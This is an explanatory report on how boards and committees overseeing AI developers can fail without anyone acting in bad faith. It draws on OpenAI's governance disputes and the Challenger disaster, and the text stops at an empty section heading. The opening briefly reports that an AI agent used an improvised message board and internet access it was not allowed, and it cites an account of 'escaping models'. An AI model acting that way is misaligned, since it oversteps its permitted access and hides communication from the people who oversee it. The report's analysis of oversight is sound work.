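# Oversight failures without wrongdoing at AI developers

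## What an oversight failure without wrongdoing is

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own) using an improvised message board and noticed internet access that the company had not allowed. The leaders who handled a security incident on the same infrastructure in early July did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

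In that account, nobody lied or suppressed a report, but some people had information that others needed and did not have.

An oversight failure without wrongdoing, or good-faith failure, happens when an oversight body does not prevent a bad decision that it had a duty and some power to prevent, even though everyone involved acted in good faith. An oversight body is a board, committee, trust or panel that is responsible for checking a developer's decisions but does not run the company day to day. People act in good faith when they are trying to do their jobs and do not knowingly deceive anyone or disregard a duty.

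The definition excludes some decisions that turn out badly. A body with no power over a decision did not fail when the decision went wrong, though whoever designed the body may have failed. Nor is it an oversight failure when directors see the right evidence in time and make a sensible decision, but are unlucky. People can be careless and still act in good faith, but only up to a point, and courts have tests for where that point lies.

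Even the OpenAI episode may not qualify, because the definition requires an oversight body and the public record does not show whether one was involved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, found no public information on whether the board's safety committee had heard about the company's earlier failures to contain its models.

### Boards, duties and safety frameworks

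OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in the US state of Delaware. A nonprofit exists to serve a stated purpose and has no shareholders to receive its profits. A board of directors governs it. One of the board's main jobs is to choose the chief executive and judge that person's work, as the law professor David Schizer testified for Elon Musk's side at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Schizer also said that the board may properly dismiss the chief executive if it finds that they are not advancing the mission, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra.

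Directors of any corporation owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and to put the interests they serve ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, those are the interests of the corporation and its shareholders. Directors of a nonprofit serve its mission and, through that mission, the people it is meant to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and Delaware's lawyers take the beneficiaries to be "all of humanity".

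A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is one. Its outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form lets directors pursue shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. The form does not fix how much each should count, so two conscientious directors can disagree about the same product release while both do their duty.

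Since October 2025 OpenAI has combined the two forms, with a nonprofit in control of a PBC that runs the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One condition requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. As of September 2026, nearly all the directors sat on both boards, according to Not For Private Gain. The same person might therefore have to disregard shareholders' interests when voting on a safety issue and then weigh them on the next agenda item.

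A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must have safeguards in place during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. Such a framework matters to overseers because once a test result reaches a threshold, somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI wrote these rules itself and can rewrite them. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

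### Who checks a developer from inside

The people closest to the facts usually belong to management. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and recommends safeguards, which company leadership can approve or reject. The group can see a great deal, but it is part of management, so it does not meet the definition of an oversight body. It also depends on staff to do the measuring, and their status is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

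A board may delegate safety oversight to a committee of a few directors. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which became an independent oversight committee under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) and can halt a release. Its members rely largely on information that management brings them or that they think to ask for. They are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, described its role in overseeing risk management as "important and challenging" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

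The full board has wider powers and can replace the chief executive. But it usually sees less detail, because it meets occasionally, oversees everything from finance to hiring, and works from summaries.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect part of its board, so they influence a particular model through the directors they choose. They may request information, but under the original terms the company could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality.

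A business partner can also take part in a review. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, says the two companies set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021. Models that reached an agreed capability threshold had to be reviewed before their first release. The companies reviewed GPT-4 and other models this way. A panel like this includes people from outside the developer, although they work for a company that wants to sell the product.

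### Who checks a developer from outside

Regulators work mostly from documents. To comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI publishes its framework, writes reports on its risk assessments and notifies authorities of incidents that meet the legal criteria. The company is the first to judge whether an incident meets those criteria, so regulators learn of many events only after the developer has noticed them, investigated them and classified them as reportable. Regulators do have a power that evaluators lack, because a developer that departs from its filed framework risks penalties under the Californian law.

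Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under state law, which gave her standing to examine OpenAI's restructuring. During the review, which took more than a year, she hired independent counsel and a financial adviser. She had considerable leverage while OpenAI wanted her agreement. The commitments she secured entitle her to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but they do not mention notice of a new model or a failed safety test.

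Some independent evaluators, outside organisations that test models and examine a developer's safeguards, now see more of the technology than any regulator does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR, a research organisation that assesses AI risks, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The developers also decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Timing also limits what evaluators can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A danger that arose while the company was using the model internally would have passed by then.

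Developers have begun to let evaluators work on their premises. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced places for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The access described in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) was much narrower. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask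 to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The people who know about a problem thus tend to be different from those with the power to act on it. The Safety Advisory Group may know exactly what a test showed, but it can only make recommendations. The board can remove the chief executive but may never hear of the test. Evaluators can publish a worrying finding, within the limits they have agreed to, but they can't make anyone act on it.

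### The chain from fact to action

For oversight to prevent a bad decision, five things have to happen in order:

1. A fact arises: someone measures or notices something that bears on the decision.
2. The fact reaches the overseer.
3. The overseer recognises the matter as theirs to decide.
4. They decide in time.
5. Someone carries out the decision.

An organisation can be fairly good at every step and still be unreliable overall. If each of the five steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). In practice the steps are not independent, and nobody has measured how often each one succeeds.

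A developer can fail to learn of a problem for ordinary reasons. Perhaps nobody ran the right test, the evaluators received the model only a week before launch, or an engineer saw something odd that resembled a dozen harmless oddities from the month before. In the last case, the engineer has no reason to pass the observation on, because nobody has yet treated it as a warning.

Information about a possible safety incident could also fail to reach directors even if every employee followed procedure and informed the right colleague. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, such an incident may come to light through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then assess its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". The published framework mentions the SSC only as a recipient of material changes to the framework itself. OpenAI's internal response plan may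 well provide for telling the committee about serious incidents, but the public text doesn't show whether it does. The team that saw the message board in May had information of this kind, and Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count its observation among several chances that the company missed.

Even if the information reaches the directors, they still have to recognize that it calls for a decision from them. OpenAI's rules reserve special treatment for "safety and security" matters, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company has not published how it interprets those words. For example, a small update to an existing model might turn out to make it much better at finding software flaws. Executives might class the update as routine product work and assume that the committee would speak up if it disagreed, while the committee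 assumes that anything serious would come to it as a formal request. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they mean that nobody makes the decision.

An overseer can also reach the right answer too late, when a launch date is public and customers have signed contracts. OpenAI's committee has sometimes gained more time because it was reviewing models before their release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed releases on many other occasions.

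The decision then has to take effect. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but that power was not enough to make the dismissal last, and he was back in the job within days.

The sections below follow the order of the chain. They cover what overseers can know, how people come to see warning signs as normal, escalation (passing a concern up to someone with the authority to act), unclear mandates, late reviews and decisions that did not hold.

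### Why the distinction from misconduct matters

Any of the five steps can also fail because someone intends it to. An executive may hide a test result from the directors, or staff may send it to the wrong place by mistake. In both cases the directors don't receive the result, so the two failures look the same to them.

Oversight failures with and without wrongdoing need different remedies. If an executive hid a result, the board can dismiss that executive and reasonably expect to receive the next one. But an honest successor will inherit the same gap if the company never had a procedure for sending such results to the board. Dismissal, the remedy that Schizer emphasised, does little to fix this kind of failure, and may make things worse if everyone concludes that the problem left with the person.

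Blaming the structure can also shield people who could have acted and did not. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's own disclosures strongly suggest that the July 2026 events were foreseeable and avoidable. That would not prove anyone was dishonest, but it is a reason to keep asking what particular people knew. Some repairs help in either case. For example, a committee that receives test results directly from the staff who produce them will learn of a bad result whether an executive hid it or forgot to mention it.

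In several of the best-known episodes, the people involved disagree about whether there was good faith. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified in May 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and dishonesty. Taken alone, it could also have an innocent explanation, since managers who considered the launch minor might not have thought to tell the board.

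Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same trial that Altman had incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. The episode could still be a good-faith failure if Altman had misunderstood the lawyers, but not if Murati is right that he was being untruthful.

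The jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati or the board. Judging good faith depends on who knew what and when, so this report describes the cases before weighing the evidence.

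## How overseers come to know less than the developers they oversee

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outside directors of OpenAI, meaning they sat on its board but did not work for the company. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University at the time, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Outside directors usually have a job elsewhere and know the company from meetings and from papers that management prepares. They depend most on the chief executive, whose work they are there to check. This creates information asymmetry, in which managers know much more than their overseers.

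Giving directors more time would only partly help. A director who read twice as many board papers would still not know what management had left out of them. Even a scrupulous manager leaves out nearly everything, because directors have only a few hours and need a summary, and whoever writes it has to guess what they would want to know.

Managers at an AI developer may be unsure of the facts themselves. According to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Toner testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which leaves no clear-cut way to test for safety. She said the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director who hears only that a model passed its review can't tell how reliable the review was.

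An obvious response is to appoint more independent directors and have them press management harder. But that can also reduce what management tells them.

### The chief executive's trade-off

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005), Adams and Ferreira use a mathematical model to explain why overseers come to know less than the people they oversee. The *Journal of Finance* published it in 2007, a few years after US lawmakers responded to corporate scandals by demanding more independent directors.

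In the model, a board has two jobs. It advises the chief executive, and it monitors, which means that directors are ready to withhold approval from management's plan and insist on another. Chief executives like advice because it makes the company more valuable and leaves the decision to them. They like monitoring less, because they may want different projects than shareholders do, may enjoy being in charge, and may lose authority over staff who learn that the board has overruled them. Directors do both jobs better when they know more about the company, but they depend on the chief executive for that knowledge. A briefing that improves the directors' advice therefore also makes it easier for them to overrule the person who gave it.

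Events in the model unfold in this order:

1. Shareholders elect a board and choose how independent it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Independent directors find monitoring less costly, because their careers do not depend on the chief executive.
2. A non-routine decision comes up, such as whether to enter a new line of business. With probability *c*, only the chief executive learns a relevant fact about the company. Otherwise the board learns it too. A higher *c* means more information asymmetry.
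3. If only the chief executive knows the fact, they choose whether to share it.
4. The board gathers some information of its own and decides how hard to monitor.
5. With probability *π*, which rises with the intensity of monitoring, the board imposes the project it prefers. With probability 1 − *π*, the chief executive keeps control and hears the board's advice.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off can shift. Suppose keeping control of the decision is worth 10 to the chief executive, or 12 with advice from a well-informed board, and losing control is worth nothing. Suppose also that telling the board the fact doubles the chance that it takes over the decision.

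| Board | Chance of losing control if silent | Chance of losing control after telling | Expected value of silence | Expected value of telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Independent | 20% | 40% | 8.0 | 7.2 |

The chief executive tells the friendly board but not the independent one. The independent board still intervenes a fifth of the time, but without knowing the fact it most needs. Adams and Ferreira show that once a board is too independent, the chief executive stops giving it information about the company. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a friendlier board, which learns more about the company even though it monitors less.

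Adams and Ferreira argue that boards don't simply punish silence because directors who spend little time in the company may not know what information they need. Sometimes the chief executive has nothing to report, and the board can't distinguish this from withholding information. If it punished every silence, it would often punish managers who had nothing to report.

The alternative is to have different people advise and monitor management. Several European countries require or allow companies to have a supervisory board that is separate from the management board. The chief executive can then seek advice from one board without giving the same information to the other. A single board can partly separate the roles by using committees, and Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee does some of a supervisory board's work. In their model, rules that make directors more independent can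 harm shareholders under a single board but not under a dual one. However, a single board achieves the best possible outcome for shareholders more often, and Adams and Ferreira would let shareholders choose between the two structures. OpenAI now has two boards, but they offer little separation because nearly all the directors sit on both.

The model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, two of which matter a good deal for AI developers. First, it measures success by shareholders' returns. A friendly board may suit a company that wants strategic advice but may be wrong for a nonprofit whose directors are there to stop a dangerous release, because they would give up some of the control that justifies having them. Second, the model treats the chief executive as the board's only inside source. If directors could learn the same information from a safety researcher, the chief executive would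 gain much less by withholding it.

The chief executive in the model also withholds information on purpose, though without lying. Real managers can end up withholding information without deciding to, for example by waiting until a plan is finished to show it to directors they expect to object. By then the directors have less chance to change it.

### When outside directors help and when they hurt

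*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) tested whether the value of outside directors depends on how easily they can learn about the company. Companies in trouble often bring in new outside directors, so simply comparing companies would make the directors seem to have caused the trouble. The study avoided this problem by using a change in the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and the New York and Nasdaq stock exchanges then required independent majorities on the whole board. Some companies had to add outsiders whether or not they were doing well, and they could be compared with companies that already complied.

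These details come from an earlier draft (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007), and the published figures may differ. The sample covered 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. In 2000, 36 per cent did not meet the rules that were introduced later. The share of companies with a majority of outside directors rose from about 76 per cent that year to 94 per cent in 2005.

Duchin and colleagues used stock analysts' forecasts of each company's earnings to estimate how hard it was for outsiders to learn about the company. They considered it hard if few analysts followed the company, if the forecasts were far off, or if the analysts disagreed widely.

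On average, adding outside directors made no difference to performance, but the effect depended on how easy it was to obtain information. Where information was easy to obtain, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of outside directors (a fairly typical difference between companies) went with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher. Where it was hard to obtain, the same increase went with a return 2.2 points lower. The increase also went with a market valuation, relative to assets, that was 11 per cent higher in the first group and 17.8 per cent lower in the second. These are large effects for a change in board membership, and Duchin and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found so little because the gains and losses cancelled out.

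Frontier AI developers are probably among the companies that outsiders find hard to assess. The facts that matter most for safety concern unreleased models, and few people outside the company can interpret them even when they have access. But the study offers only an analogy, since it measured profits and market value, not accidents. Outside directors who lower profits by blocking a dangerous product might be doing their job well. Analysts' forecasts are also only a rough guide to what directors knew.

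How hard it is for a board to get information can also change. Armstrong, in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, found evidence that companies can alter their transparency to suit a particular board's needs. This is more hopeful than the friendly-boards model, in which greater independence can cause managers to share less. It also means that appointing outsiders is not enough if the company doesn't change what information they see.

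### How a concern gets lost on the way up

Suppose that an engineer raises a concern, and that it has to pass through a team leader, a department head, a senior executive and the chief executive before the board hears it. Each of them passes it on with probability 0.8. Nobody in the chain is especially careless, but the chance that the concern arrives is only

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Now add a second route to the board, perhaps a safety researcher who meets a director from time to time. It is a poor route that works only 40 per cent of the time. If it works or fails independently of the first, the board misses the concern only when both routes fail, so the chance of arrival is

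1 − (1 − 0.41) × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.65.

Adding the second route, even though it is unreliable, helps as much as raising each person's reliability on the original route from 0.8 to about 0.9, or cutting that route's four layers to two.

The numbers are made up, and assuming the routes are independent is optimistic. Two routes often begin with the same person, and if that person doesn't think a concern is worth raising, it won't travel by either one. People who work together also tend to agree on what counts as serious, and a researcher who is afraid to annoy the chief executive by raising a concern in a meeting may be just as afraid to mention it to a director over coffee.

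Such overlap reduces the share of concerns that reach the board. Suppose half of all concerns look alarming and half look routine. The main route carries 70 per cent of the alarming-looking concerns and 12 per cent of the routine-looking ones, and the second route carries 70 and 10 per cent. On average the routes are about as reliable as before, at 41 and 40 per cent, but together they now deliver only 56 per cent of concerns, not 65. The board learns of 91 per cent of the alarming-looking concerns and 21 per cent of the others, so the second route barely helps if a real danger looks routine.

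Overlap between sources can also make evidence look stronger than it is. In 2023 OpenAI's directors were hearing concerns about Altman from Murati and from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director. According to The Verge (2026), Murati had by some accounts passed Sutskever a large amount of material, including screenshots, before he took a 52-page memo to the board. Directors who heard about the same incident from both could easily have counted one witness as two.

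### What OpenAI's directors learned late

OpenAI's board, in the year before it dismissed Altman in November 2023, is the best-documented case of a board that lacked information about the AI developer it oversaw. Three issues recur in the former directors' accounts.

The earliest example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner discovered through screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and colleagues, she testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to a board that was not "very informed about things", but it led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, however, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that such a large event had happened without any communication to the board, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally.

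Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she has children with Musk and his lawyers represented her. But she had left the board before it dismissed Altman, and she sent him a message of support afterwards. Her testimony makes it less likely that the directors who dismissed him thought up the complaint about ChatGPT later.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

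OpenAI's directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant that OpenAI's investors would not receive its profits. Directors can't learn about an executive's financial interests from the company's products, so they rely on the executive to disclose them. McCauley testified that board members were worried about Altman's failure to disclose possible conflicts of interest, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

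McCauley joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit structure that was supposed to resist pressure from investors. According to Piedmont Exedra's summary of her testimony, the structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. By 2023 she had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said the board's main means of overseeing the business was in question because directors could not be confident that what they heard "allowed us to make decisions in an informed way".

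She also testified that the board was hearing of others at the company who copied Altman's dishonesty. If they did, several of the layers between staff and the board would have become less reliable at the same time.

Both former directors say that much of this was deliberate. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes a 2024 interview in which Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley described a "culture of lying and culture of deceit" at the trial and said there was a crisis every few months.

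### How Altman and OpenAI have replied

Altman denies being dishonest. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that on the witness stand in May 2026 he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened the cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say so.

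He said he was not aware of some of the particular accusations, KEYT reported, and told Molo he had not heard McCauley's testimony, according to Futurism. He said the directors who dismissed him in 2023 would say only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to explain why. He testified that he was completely shocked. He said of his relations with the board, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings", according to live coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026).

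Sam Altman said that he had never received any money from the startup fund and had controlled it only temporarily. He said he held the position because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and there would have been adverse tax consequences if anyone else had held it. He also said that he recuses himself from transactions between companies he has an interest in and lets their boards decide. His answer explains why he held the fund and addresses the suspicion that he profited from it, but it doesn't explain why the directors were surprised. In the same coverage, he gave no comparable answer about the ChatGPT launch or the three GPT-4 enhancements.

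Altman's lawyers objected to Molo's questioning of him. In a legal brief, they accused Molo of presenting "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. OpenAI has argued that Musk, who owns a competing AI company, sued to weaken a rival.

The company's new board had already answered Toner in 2024. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He cited an independent review of the dismissal, which had found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. He also noted that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return, Silicon UK reported. Taylor and fellow director Larry Summers then replied in *The Economist* to an article Toner and McCauley had published there. They disputed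 the former directors' allegations, The Decoder reported, and wrote that the board was taking "commensurate steps to ensure safety and security", according to Business Insider.

Taylor and Toner both dispute the popular theory that the directors panicked over a dangerous new technology. But the list in Taylor's statement leaves out statements to the board itself, which were what Toner and McCauley complained about.

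### Silence and false statements

Information asymmetry alone could explain the ChatGPT episode if managers thought the launch was minor and no rule required them to report releases to the board. In the reported testimony, none of the three former directors mentioned a written list of events that management had to report. If no such list existed, the directors bear some of the responsibility, since a board can ask for one. Adams and Ferreira are right that directors often don't know what to ask for, but product launches, safety approvals and the chief executive's financial interests are not obscure subjects.

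Toner's inference about the launch is also milder than an accusation of lying. A chief executive who is not motivated to help a board may not bother to inform it. Ignoring a clear duty to report is not good faith, but a manager can neglect an unwritten duty without noticing.

The startup fund can be partly explained in a similar way. An executive who saw the arrangement as a temporary tax convenience might not have thought it worth mentioning. The directors still needed to know about it, because they had to judge whether Altman's interests could conflict with OpenAI's.

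The former directors rest much of their case on repetition. Toner said in 2024 that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and that it took years of this for the four directors who dismissed him to conclude that they couldn't believe what he told them. How much repeated surprises prove depends on what else could have caused them. If each surprise were twice as likely under a manager who hides things as under one who is honest but careless, five independent surprises would multiply the odds of concealment by 32. But a missing reporting rule would produce repeated surprises even under an entirely honest manager, and the fifth would then add little evidence to the first.

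A missing rule cannot explain false statements. Altman did report to the board on the GPT-4 enhancements, but by the insiders' account what he reported was wrong. The directors had no report directly from the joint panel to compare with his. This asymmetry explains why they could not see the error at the time, but not how it arose. Altman may have misunderstood the panel, repeated somebody else's mistake, or described approvals he expected as though he already had them. Murati testified that he told people what they wanted to hear, and a chief executive with that habit could also mislead directors whenever the truth was awkward, without any plan to deceive them. If Altman knew his statement was untrue, though, he did not make it in good faith.

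The accusation hardest to explain as poor reporting concerns Toner's seat on the board. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She says that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board, and McCauley alleged in testimony that he had misled another director about McCauley's own intentions on Toner's removal. Directors can check such a claim by asking one another, without management's help. To check the claim about the GPT-4 enhancements, they would have needed the joint panel's record of what it had approved and when it had told Altman.

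## How warning signs come to look normal

OpenAI's former directors say they lacked facts. But people who have the facts can also miss the danger, because they have already decided what facts of that kind mean.

The British sociologist Barry Turner was one of the first to study how this happens. He read official inquiry reports on British disasters and argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that the disasters had usually been developing for years. Bills and colleagues (2023) set out his sequence in *Barry Turner*. An organisation begins with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and takes precautions based on them. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misread them. Eventually something happens that nobody can overlook, and the disaster begins. Rescuers improvise, an inquiry follows, and the organisation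 adopts new beliefs.

Turner gave several reasons why people overlook such events. They may hold rigid assumptions or dismiss complaints from outsiders. They may work on a visible problem, a "decoy", while a bigger one grows. For example, staff at an AI developer might put so much effort into stopping a model from answering dangerous questions that nobody looks closely at what it can do with internet access. The relevant information may be scattered among several people. Safety rules may be so out of date that nobody notices when someone breaks them, and people are reluctant to fear the worst.

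Turner thought the last mistake before a disaster mattered relatively little, because so much had already gone wrong by then. He also doubted that managers could ever pay attention to everything. Organisations coordinate, he wrote, by persuading decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". Overseers from the same field as the managers may neglect those things too.

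### O-ring damage before Challenger

One of the most closely studied incubation periods ended on 28 January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in one of its two booster rockets.

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Neither organization expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, according to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

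In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable", and over the next 15 months he wrote two memos objecting to the design. The commission found no reply to them. Thiokol's engineers did not believe the opening would cause significant problems.

The rings were first damaged in flight on the shuttle's second mission. On each of the occasions below, NASA either had a reason to keep flying or did not discuss the damage.

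| Flight | What inspectors found | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The review for the next flight did not cover it; Thiokol suspected holes in the putty that shielded the rings |
| February 1984 | Erosion of two primary rings | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
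| January 1985 | Soot beyond the primary rings and the first heat damage to a secondary ring, after record cold | The damage seemed consistent with earlier cases, and such cold was unlikely to return |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring had also eroded | Engineers concluded that a leak test had missed a faulty seal, and they raised the test pressure |

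These were serious attempts to understand the problem, but NASA kept raising the amount of erosion it accepted. The original design allowed none. By March 1984 NASA accepted up to 0.090 inches, only about 5 per cent less than the depth at which a ring had still sealed in the laboratory. The ring from April 1985 had lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joints, it was also suspect for the joints between segments. Mulloy replied that the ring had never been able to seal, and that the stricter leak test would catch this in future.

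The leak test contributed to the damage. Technicians pumped air into the joint to check the seal, and the air could blow holes in the putty. During launch, hot gas shot through these holes onto the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage to those joints rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent. Engineers at both organisations knew about the connection, but they wanted to be sure that the rings were sealing.

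In December 1982 NASA's Marshall center formally accepted that the joint's second ring might not work as a backup, but managers went on believing that they usually had two seals. A top-level review in February 1985 accepted the latest damage partly because of "redundancy".

After the damage of April 1985, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which under Marshall's rules meant that someone had to solve the problem or explain why it would not recur before the next flight. He then waived it six times in a row. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem even though its engineers were still looking for a solution. The commission asked the Thiokol manager who had drafted the request why he did so, and he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

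### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January was far colder than for any earlier launch. At 8.45 the evening before, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest flight so far.

According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued on the call that cold, stiff rubber would be slower to seal the joint. When asked to quantify the effect, he said he couldn't. Somebody else noted that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

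Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Then Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

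Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues tried instead to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not. He said he should have noticed the switch. An AI developer's safety committee could be in the same position if managers expect it to prove that a model is dangerous before it delays a release.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. The managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no pattern, but they left out the undamaged flights. With those included, the commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding all four of the coldest flights among the seven damaged ones would have been about 0.3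 per cent:

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003.

The pattern was harder to see at the time than this suggests. The count covers only the joints between segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. Nozzle joints had suffered damage on many warm days, with the worst case at 75°F.

### Normalisation and structural secrecy

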